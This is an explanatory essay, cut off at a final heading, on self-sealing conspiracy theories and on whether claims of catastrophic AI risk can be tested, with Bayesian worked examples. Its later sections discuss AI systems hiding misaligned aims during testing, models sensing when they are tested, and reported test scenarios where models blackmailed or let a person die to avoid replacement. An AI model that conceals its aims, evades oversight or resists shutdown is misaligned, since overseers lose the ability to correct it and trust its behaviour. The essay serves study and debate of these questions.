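Particularists, who think we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, have recently argued that critics switch between three senses of "self-sealing". The term can mean that believers resist counter-evidence to some extent, as scientists and nearly everyone else do. It can mean that believers would resist any counter-evidence. Or it can mean only that someone could always invent an excuse for the theory, which, as Duhem pointed out, is true of any theory.

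Total resistance would be irrational, but particularists say that critics have offered little evidence for it beyond stories about frustrating arguments. Critics can easily show that believers resist some evidence, or that they could always find another excuse, but neither distinguishes conspiracy theories from other theories. According to particularists, critics show that conspiracy theories are self-sealing in these harmless senses, then condemn them as if they had shown total resistance.

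Particularists make a similar complaint about Boudry, who rejects any theory that can survive only if its conspirators have almost superhuman intelligence and power. They argue that his test, taken literally, rules out few popular theories. If he means only that the conspirators must be rich and well connected, that is no reason to reject a theory, because such people do sometimes conspire.

The charge is partly fair to Napolitano, who relies on common experience rather than a survey when she writes that anyone who has met a conspiracy theorist will know how useless counter-evidence is. But her main argument does not depend on how many people are like this. She accepts that belief in a conspiracy justifies some resistance to evidence, argues only that total resistance is irrational, and says that finding out how common total resistance is would take empirical research.

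Boudry can give a different answer, because his regress does not depend on anyone's stubbornness. Even a perfectly open-minded person who wants to keep the theory after several honest inquiries has to suppose that the plot was very well hidden or very large, and either supposition makes the theory less probable. This seems to be the critics' strongest argument. However, it doesn't establish Boudry's further claim that we should by now reject almost all popular conspiracy theories. Testing that claim would require examining the theories and how thoroughly people have investigated each one.

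### Judging theories by their type

Dentith, a particularist, accepts in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) that some features make a theory suspicious. A theory may be suspicious because it has lasted for years without gaining any evidence, closely resembles theories that have already failed, or contradicts almost everything we know, as the theory that lizard people rule the world does. It may also be suspicious because it describes a plot that somebody would have benefited from revealing, but nobody has revealed it.

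Dentith thinks these features justify only a weak suspicion, which helps busy people decide what to look into first. Someone has to investigate a theory before concluding that it is false. For example, inquiries have repeatedly found no truth in the claim that climate scientists are secretly exaggerating their results. But climate scientists could start doing so tomorrow in the hope of forcing governments to act, and a true report of this would look just like the false ones.

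Noordhof takes a position between the particularists and those who distrust conspiracy theories in general. He identifies four features, and holds that if people are aware that a theory has any of them, it is wrong for them to believe it without strong evidence:

- It contradicts a well-supported official account.
- It contradicts what most independent experts think.
- Its supporters explain away counter-evidence without ever testing their explanations.
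- It relies on guesses about people's motives, which can fit almost any behaviour.

Noordhof assumes only that experts are usually more reliable than the alternatives. He makes an exception for countries whose governments control which experts people hear.

Basham argues that a competent conspiracy would leave no evidence, so we should be agnostic when we find none. Noordhof replies that we have options besides belief and perfect neutrality. We can think a conspiracy possible but much less likely than not, as in the example with odds of 1 to 745.

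Part of the dispute is over the definition of "conspiracy theory". Napolitano and Boudry point out in *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?* that some conspiracy theories are obviously true if the term covers any theory about a conspiracy, but none is reasonable to believe if it covers only unfounded ones. Dentith and Tsapos (2024) answer in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* that the choice of definition is not arbitrary, and that researchers asking whether belief in conspiracy theories is irrational should not start by defining it as irrational.

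Particularists also dispute whether the record of similar theories should count against a new one. They object that any theory belongs to many categories with different records, so judging it by one of them is unfair. Choosing the category is a real problem, as it was for the base rate of true scientific theories. But prior odds need some basis, and a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient starts from how common the disease is. A poor record among similar theories is a good reason to start with low odds, as long as evidence about the particular case can still raise them.

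### Do believers ignore all counter-evidence?

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, gave the evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model the researchers had instructed to answer that evidence. A comparison group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

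Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The reduction persisted two months later and also occurred among people with deeply held beliefs. In a follow-up study, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts. This suggests participants were responding to the evidence and not just to a polite conversation.

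Particularists cite these experiments against the claim that conspiracy theorists are immune to evidence, and the experiments do count strongly against it as a claim about believers in general. But most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and people who agree to take part in such a study may be more open to argument than those who refuse. Napolitano also counts a belief as self-insulated if evidence can lower a person's confidence only to a certain level. A single conversation cannot show whether more evidence would have lowered it further.

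*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was for decades the best-known evidence that believers ignore failed predictions. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that beings from space had told her a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their assistants joined the group, posing as believers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had prevented the disaster, and followers who had avoided publicity began trying to win converts.

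In a 2025 article based on Festinger's newly unsealed papers, Thomas Kelly challenged this account. He reported that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due, and that it soon stopped doing so and broke up after the prediction failed. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken had let members treat him as a spiritual authority, and observers had made up psychic messages. Even if some members did become more committed for a while, people secretly working for the researchers had encouraged them.

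If Kelly is right, the book is very poor evidence that people usually believe more firmly after a prediction fails. The case also doesn't show that they simply accept the failure, because the flood was only one of Martin's claims and she went on reporting messages from space beings for decades.

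## Whether claims of catastrophic AI risk can be tested

Dorothy Martin predicted a flood on a specific date, so her followers could see that it had not come. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity more often give a probability than a date. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

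Suppose Hubinger had said the chance of human extinction by 2036 was exactly 10%, and a sceptic thinks it is practically zero. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio will be about 0.9, because Hubinger gave survival a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it nearly 100%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then give Hubinger about a 47% chance of being right. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to do the calculation. Most of the useful evidence therefore has to come from the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

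### The steps to a catastrophe

The usual argument has four steps, and people can already test part of each.

| Step | What people can test now | What they cannot test yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become very capable | How well present systems do difficult tasks, and how fast they improve | Whether they will improve enough to overpower humanity |
| Training gives them unintended aims | Whether present systems pursue aims their developers tried to remove | Whether far more capable systems would |
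| They hide those aims | Whether systems behave differently when they seem to be under observation | Whether a system that could hide its aims perfectly is doing so |
| The result is a catastrophe | Whether security and oversight work against present systems | Whether they would work against far more capable ones |

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for catastrophic AI risk to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In the paper, "destroy" means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

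Humanity survives if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each could be false. AI may never become extremely powerful, because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If it does, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that tries. Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection and multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

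| Chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 68% | about 1% |
| 82% | about 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues work through the figures of 10%, 50% and 90%, and conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. The other two rows make this less clear. Someone who gives each layer a 68% chance of working is not wildly confident about any of them, but gets a total risk of only about 1%. But 68% may be generous for the last layer, which has to work against systems that are already extremely powerful and have a reason to destroy us.

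50% is not a neutral figure for someone who has no idea, either. If the same person divided the protection into five layers and gave each 50%, the risk would fall from about 6% to about 3%, although nothing in the world had changed. People can use the calculation to see what their opinions imply, but they still need evidence for those opinions.

The time span matters too. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and point out that small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if that yearly risk halved every ten years as oversight improved, the total risk would never exceed about 1.5%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to keep returning, because developers will use each gain in safety to build something more powerful. People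 can check that claim against what developers do.

A forecast with no date is also hard to test. If AI stopped improving in 2030 because developers had run out of data, this would be good evidence against a catastrophe by 2040 but only weak evidence against one by the year 3000.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) trained by anything like present methods would have aims very different from ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training with evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce but also gave them a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict.

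Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. They run Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make them wrong. They argue that a theory of what training does should also predict something about existing AI systems, which can be tested without building a hostile superintelligence. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is, they argue, "functionally unfalsifiable".

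Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable in practice for now. They also complain that the pair's conduct makes it unfalsifiable. They say the pair did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then insisted that the theory had always been compatible with both.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory. They wrote in November 2025 that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet this rarely if ever happens, even though millions of people use AI every day. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly on the test. A theory cannot be both untestable and refuted, and Popper and Grünbaum similarly disagreed about which criticism applied to Freud's.

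In a line-by-line reply, S.K. denies that the theory predicts such plots yet. S.K. argues that no known system could survive without people or take over from them, so a system that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. This is a reasonable answer, but if the theory allows present systems to behave well, it did not clearly predict that they would behave badly either.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of case, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say that such behaviour is to be expected if AI systems have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours.

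The two sides are comparing the theory with different rivals. Suppose such a list had an 80% chance of appearing if AI systems have alien drives, 80% if they have picked up human vices, and 20% if it is easy to make them nice. The list then favours alien drives over easy niceness by 4 to 1, but not over human vices. It supports the second step of the argument, that training produces unintended aims, but does not show how strange those aims are.

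S.K. replies that some AI behaviour does look alien, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals, and that human drives might be dangerous enough, given what people have done to one another.

### The co-worker's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. They add that many different aims could lead it to act nicely, and that most of those would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them single-mindedly.

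Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. If a co-worker brings home-made cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone. Many motives would explain the cookies, and perhaps most of them are not generous. But nobody should take the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence for it.

Bringing cookies to work has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about whether a co-worker is a poisoner, since a poisoner would bring them too. People eat the cookies because they know from long experience that hardly any co-workers are poisoners, so the prior odds of poisoning are tiny. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. The analogy therefore assumes a low prior for AI, where the prior is in dispute.

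The argument that AI is dangerous because many of its possible aims would end badly has a weakness. The number of such aims does not show how probable they are, because training does not produce aims at random. Barnett and colleagues think training is quite precise, because developers adjust every connection in an AI system directly, whereas evolution can shape a brain only through the genes, which hold little of what the brain will contain. They compare training an AI to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. The child will very probably come to think so too.

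Cappelen and colleagues agree that the aims are not random, but draw a more worrying conclusion. Companies want AI workers that promote their success, and often conflict with one another, so developers may deliberately train systems to compete with some people on behalf of others. Even an AI with no such aim might compete with us for energy and materials, or resist our control. These arguments are about what training and competition are likely to produce, so they are a better guide to the prior than a count of possible aims.

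### Waiting for proof that would come too late

Defenders of the risk claim correctly point out that nobody can wait to observe human extinction before believing in it, but this excuses a lack of direct evidence only for the last step, extinction itself. People can sometimes assess a fatal outcome without causing it. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, and they could trust the calculation because it relied on physics they could check in other ways.

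Defenders can also correctly say that an untested claim may be true, but such a claim has only its prior probability. A more interesting reply is that the optimists are in the same position, since "Superintelligent AI will be safe" is also a forecast about something nobody has seen.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2024 dialogue about a fraudulent investment scheme. The scheme's spokesman says that it has always paid its investors, and accuses anyone who predicts a collapse of preferring theory to evidence. But such a fraud pays out until it runs short of new investors, so the past payments are about as likely under a fraud as under an honest scheme. Predicting that the payments will continue also requires a theory about where the money comes from.

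Barnett and colleagues could answer that their forecast is easier to refute than a forecast of eventual doom, which a year without disaster can't disprove. They expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. That forecast could prove wrong in any year. In its support, they cite how much better OpenAI's language models became at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

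That is a real difference, but the optimists can also protect their forecast from refutation by counting every problem as one more thing for developers to fix. To keep it testable, they would need to say which failures would change their minds. One candidate is an unintended aim that kept returning for years after developers had tried to remove it.

Yudkowsky often compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a much stronger player. You cannot predict the player's moves, but you can predict that you will lose. So someone might be unable to say how an AI would defeat humanity and still be right that it would. But the chess prediction relies on a long record of stronger players beating weaker ones at the same game, and on both players wanting to win. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and anyone making the argument has to show that it would be playing against us.

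### Does safety now say anything about safety later?

Yudkowsky and Soares discount present systems mainly because of what they call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

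Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, people can learn from systems that can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI systems to enslaved dragons, which would roast their masters once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave.

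A gradual transition would give people more chances to find problems, but they might not find the ones that matter later, because a system might have no reason to resist until resistance could succeed. How much we can learn about later systems by testing today's depends on how similar the two are in the relevant respect, as it did for Slater's clusters of properties. If a system follows instructions when it has nothing to gain by disobeying, that may be weak evidence that it would follow them when it had a great deal to gain.

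If present behaviour is weak evidence, it is weak for both sides, so Yudkowsky and Soares cannot treat blackmail as important and friendliness as meaningless just because that suits their argument. They can partly defend giving blackmail more weight, because developers work hard to make their systems friendly. Friendliness is therefore likely whatever the underlying aims are, while blackmail is surprising and so more informative. But by conservation of expected evidence, if a model's use of blackmail in a test would raise the probability of misalignment, passing the test must lower it at least slightly.

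### A problem too complex to solve?

The physicists of 1945 had a theory they could use to calculate the danger. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would need before anyone could do the same for AI. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They name this hypothesis after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

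Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be quite inaccurate and still help settle whether Bob is right, but it must at least include the Moon's motion. They apply the same idea to each step of an argument for extinction risk from AI.

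| Step in the argument | What a model must include | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Things people value, such as happiness, that are not simple built-in parts | A game with one button for "help" and one for "harm" |
| An AI with a flawed goal gains by taking things apart for resources | A world where it can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue made of fixed objects |
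| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI gets round any restrictions | At least one way round them | A copy of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step by imagining a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, rub out the chalk, or find a method its designers had not thought of.

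A rigorous proof would also require experts to find a strategy for the AI in the model and show that it was close to the best possible. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Each feature in the table makes the task harder, so a model with all of them may be too complex to solve. The alternative is to experiment, but that may mean building increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

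They say "might" because they have not proved that every adequate model is too complex. They also suggest that researchers could split the question into smaller ones and solve those separately. Their hypothesis is about an AI with no limit on how well it pursues its goal. Even a proof of it might not apply to a real AI, which might never come close to that extreme. Their argument also applies to optimists, who would need an equally complex model to prove that extinction will not happen.

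### When a clean record might be a disguise

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual work a person can, with belief in a conspiracy. He calls such a machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". This broader criticism applies as much to people who expect AGI to save the world as to those who expect it to end the world.

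Belief in AGI somewhat resembles a conspiracy theory, since believers can keep postponing the date when AGI will arrive. But people can measure how capable AI systems are, so the claim that AGI will arrive is the most testable step in the argument for catastrophic risk. Most believers also do not claim that anyone is hiding the evidence, so their belief is not a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense.

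The comparison fits the third step better, because a scheming AI would itself be a kind of conspirator. It would behave well under observation, so someone who fears scheming might say that good behaviour proves nothing, or even that it is suspicious. This reasoning might make the claim that an AI is scheming impossible to falsify.

Suppose an AI system has a prior probability of 0.5 of being benign, 0.2 of being misaligned but concealing it, and 0.3 of being openly misaligned. A benign system has a 0.9 chance of a clean record in testing, because testers sometimes raise false alarms. A concealing system also has a 0.9 chance, and an openly misaligned one has a 0.1 chance. The total probability of a clean record is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.66. Dividing each term by 0.66 gives the probabilities after a clean record, which are about 0.68 for benign, 0.27 for concealed misalignment and 0.05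 for open misalignment.

| Hypothesis | Before testing | Chance of a clean record | After a clean record | After a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Misaligned and concealing | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Misaligned and open | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

After a clean record, the probability that the system is concealing its aims rises from 0.20 to 0.27, because the record nearly rules out open misalignment and the probability it loses is split between concealed misalignment and alignment. But the total probability of misalignment, open or concealed, falls from 0.50 to 0.32. So someone who becomes more worried about concealment after a clean record may be reasoning correctly, as long as they become less worried about misalignment overall. Their reasoning is self-sealing only if their overall worry stays the same or grows whatever the test shows.

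More tests of the same kind soon stop helping, and a thousand clean results would be little more informative than three. The benign and concealing systems pass equally often, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 2 however many tests they pass. The probability of misalignment therefore can't fall below 2 in 7, or about 29%.

To do better, testers need a method that a concealing system would often fail. They might examine its internal workings, or give it an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Suppose a benign system would pass such a test 90% of the time, a concealing one 50% and an open one 10%. If a system passes this test after its first clean record, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 0.32 to about 0.19. S.K. says that the best current models are probably aware when people are testing them. If so, the 50% may be too high or too low, depending on how well testers can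 disguise the test. Testers still need evidence for these figures, and could get it by training some systems to conceal an aim and counting how many they catch.

The concealment hypothesis can also be tested on weaker systems. If training tends to produce hidden aims, some systems should form such aims before they are good at hiding them, and testers should catch their clumsy attempts to do so. If testers looked hard for many years and never found any, the hypothesis would lose support. Its defenders could avoid this only by adding that systems never try to hide anything until they can do it well, which would lower the hypothesis's prior probability.

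### A search for questions that would change minds

People who disagree about the distant future may also disagree about the next few years, and events can then show who was closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such short-term disagreements. Its researchers had found in a 2022 tournament that specialists and experienced general forecasters gave very different estimates of the main risks to humanity, and they wanted to know why.

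The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and others sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The two groups discussed the arguments and tried to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about the risk by 2100.

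| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Participants' estimates of the risk by 2100 hardly converged, and many said that the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

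People can expect new evidence to narrow a disagreement without violating conservation of expected evidence, because they can expect it to move someone else's view. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, thinks the answer to a related question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and would move to 25% after a "yes" and 15% after a "no". A sceptic who gives "yes" only a 10% chance should expect the worried forecaster to end up at about 16% on average. The worried forecaster may likewise expect the sceptic's estimate to rise. A question is therefore a good test when the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is and would both change their estimates of the risk after learning the answer.

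The groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The figures are not directly comparable, because the longer-term question also covered a large fall in population and very low well-being. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how soon AI could cause great harm, not whether it ever could.

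The study is small, and the researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the medians do not represent specialists or forecasters in general. Its main result also depends on which questions the participants thought of, and they may have missed a better one. The result is still informative because the participants spent weeks looking for evidence that would settle the matter by 2030 and expected to find so little.

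### Should governments use these probabilities?

Politicians have begun to cite such estimates. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the American senator Bernie Sanders, when calling for a response to the risk, referred to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. For an AI catastrophe, there are no similar past events and there is no such theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason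 to think that anyone's judgement is accurate on this question.

A good record on other questions does not help much, because it is very hard to tell whether someone is good at estimating small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, when the true chance of each is 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens, and there would be a 37% chance of this even if the forecaster were right. So after 100 forecasts that were ten times too high, the likelihood ratio against the forecaster would probably be only about 2.5.

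Prospect's article also disputes the assumption that the people who build AI know best how dangerous it is. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where critics of the industry get little attention. Building AI does take different skills from forecasting its effects. But the critics have no record of forecasting extinctions either, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates of the risk, whether high or low.

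Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government restricting what its citizens may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number reflecting someone's personal judgement is not such a reason. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk proved negligible.

The case for precaution is that a government cannot avoid taking a view on the risk. If it does nothing because the probability is unknown, it is acting as though the probability were low. People also prepare for disasters that have never happened, and if the loss would be permanent, they do not usually wait for a reliable estimate of its frequency.

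A government often needs to know only whether the probability of catastrophe is above some threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the probability is above 1 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. If it costs 100 units, the threshold is 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave final estimates of 20% and 0.12%, so both should support the 1-unit measure, though the sceptics' estimate is only just above the threshold. Only the group that estimated 20% should support the 100-unit measure.

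Independent testing of AI systems might be an inexpensive measure, while a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be an expensive one. The disputed probabilities therefore matter most for the most expensive policies, where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest. Assuming a larger loss does not solve this problem. If the assumed loss were a billion units instead of 10,000, the threshold for the expensive measure would fall to one in a million, and the same reasoning would support expensive protection against almost any disaster someone could describe. It would also support both banning advanced AI and allowing it, since a ban might prevent AI from helping with another catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

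## How predictions made by AI-risk arguments have fared

People have warned about advanced AI for long enough that some of their predictions have come true or failed. In a written conversation in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about how much the theory behind Yudkowsky's warnings needed a track record of predictions.

The theory is about how goal-directed minds plan. According to expected utility theory, an agent scores each action by multiplying how much it wants each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expects any AI that is good enough at solving new problems to plan roughly like this. Such an AI would look for ways around obstacles to its goals.

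Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had usually noticed its implications before anyone derived them. For example, it implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, but it could have been wrong, since people might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He added that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do.

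Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he said people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits them, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to apply in areas nobody had thought of. His example was probability theory, which led to the central limit theorem (averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky doubted that this standard suited an idea as simple as expected utility. If the theorem counted as a successful prediction, he argued, so should every algorithm that uses expected utility, and he thought that would make the standard too easy to meet.

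Yudkowsky is right that a fact can support a theory even if everyone knew it beforehand. But the facts he cited are mostly about people, and the dispute was about AI. Ngo later explained that he wanted predictions to help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. For instance, people say that money flows, but nobody would expect to forecast the economy using fluid dynamics.

### A prediction about bacteria

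In an online comment, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tried to supply what Ngo had asked for. Bacteria need many chemicals and can often turn one into another and back. Wentworth predicted that biologists could give each chemical, including the ones that carry energy, a "value" such that a bacterium suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

Suppose a bacterium turned A into B, B into C and C back into A, and used energy worth 1 unit at each step. B would have to be worth at least 1 more than A, C at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C. No values can satisfy all three conditions, so a bacterium that kept this loop running would contradict the prediction.

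Wentworth had seen no experimental results, so this was an advance prediction. But he added that if it failed, the cell was probably using the energy for something biologists did not yet understand. Another commenter objected that no result seemed able to count against the theory. Wentworth answered that biologists could look for the hidden use, and that if they found none, that would count heavily against the theory. Astronomers could likewise look for the unseen planets Le Verrier proposed.

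A successful prediction would provide little evidence about AI, however. Natural selection tends to remove waste, so a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect bacteria to avoid pointless loops. The prediction is harder to guess for a network of hundreds of reactions, but it would still be about efficiency in cells, not whether training gives an AI dangerous aims.

### Resources and shutdown

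Other predictions are more directly about AI. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made early predictions about how AI systems would behave. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined and then left OpenAI, forecast how fast AI would improve.

| Prediction | Made by | Rival expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed AI will resist shutdown and seek resources unless designers prevent it | Omohundro (2008), Bostrom (2014) | AI will do neither unless someone builds it in | Some models resist in tests designed to tempt them |
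| AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky (2021), at least 16% | Christiano, 8% | Gold in July 2025 |
| A year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | Kokotajlo (2021) | No specific rival | Largely right, with some wrong dates |
| A detailed scenario of fast progress from 2025 | Kokotajlo and others (2025) | Slower progress | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 |

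Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. The robot can't win at chess if it is turned off, so it would have a reason to resist even if it didn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom made the same argument about almost any final goal.

In 2008 nobody had an AI that could test this prediction. By 2025 Anthropic had put ten models in an invented scenario where they could let a person die to avoid being replaced or changed. According to *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nine of the ten showed or acted out a willingness to do it. The page also quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4, which generally preferred ethical ways to preserve itself but sometimes resorted to blackmail when it had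 none and its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the released version, but more common than in earlier models.

These results count against the view that an AI will resist shutdown only if someone designs it to, since no developer intended its model to blackmail anyone. They are weaker evidence for Omohundro's explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for survival, so a model might resist because it is continuing a familiar story. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training a model on text without such stories. If it still resisted, and only when shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, the evidence would favour Omohundro's explanation.

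### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. The previous November, Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% or higher and Christiano had put it at 8%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later accepted that he had lost.

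Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or what Christiano called one "bit" of credit. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky being the better guide to this kind of question. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Both men thought gold unlikely, which is a reason not to treat either forecast as a great success.

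Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden transition from 30% to 50%. But he thought the result would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence". He had never worked on proving theorems by computer, and he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. One commenter suggested that observers should shift their trust by a factor of only about 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question.

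The contest was also a poor measure. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but that year it had one exceptionally hard one. Neither model solved it, and the five problems they did solve were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed progress mainly in reliability, because the models had one attempt and left no logical gaps. With a more typical set of problems, the medals might have come a year earlier or later, which would have changed the forecasters' scores.

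### Grading "AI 2027"

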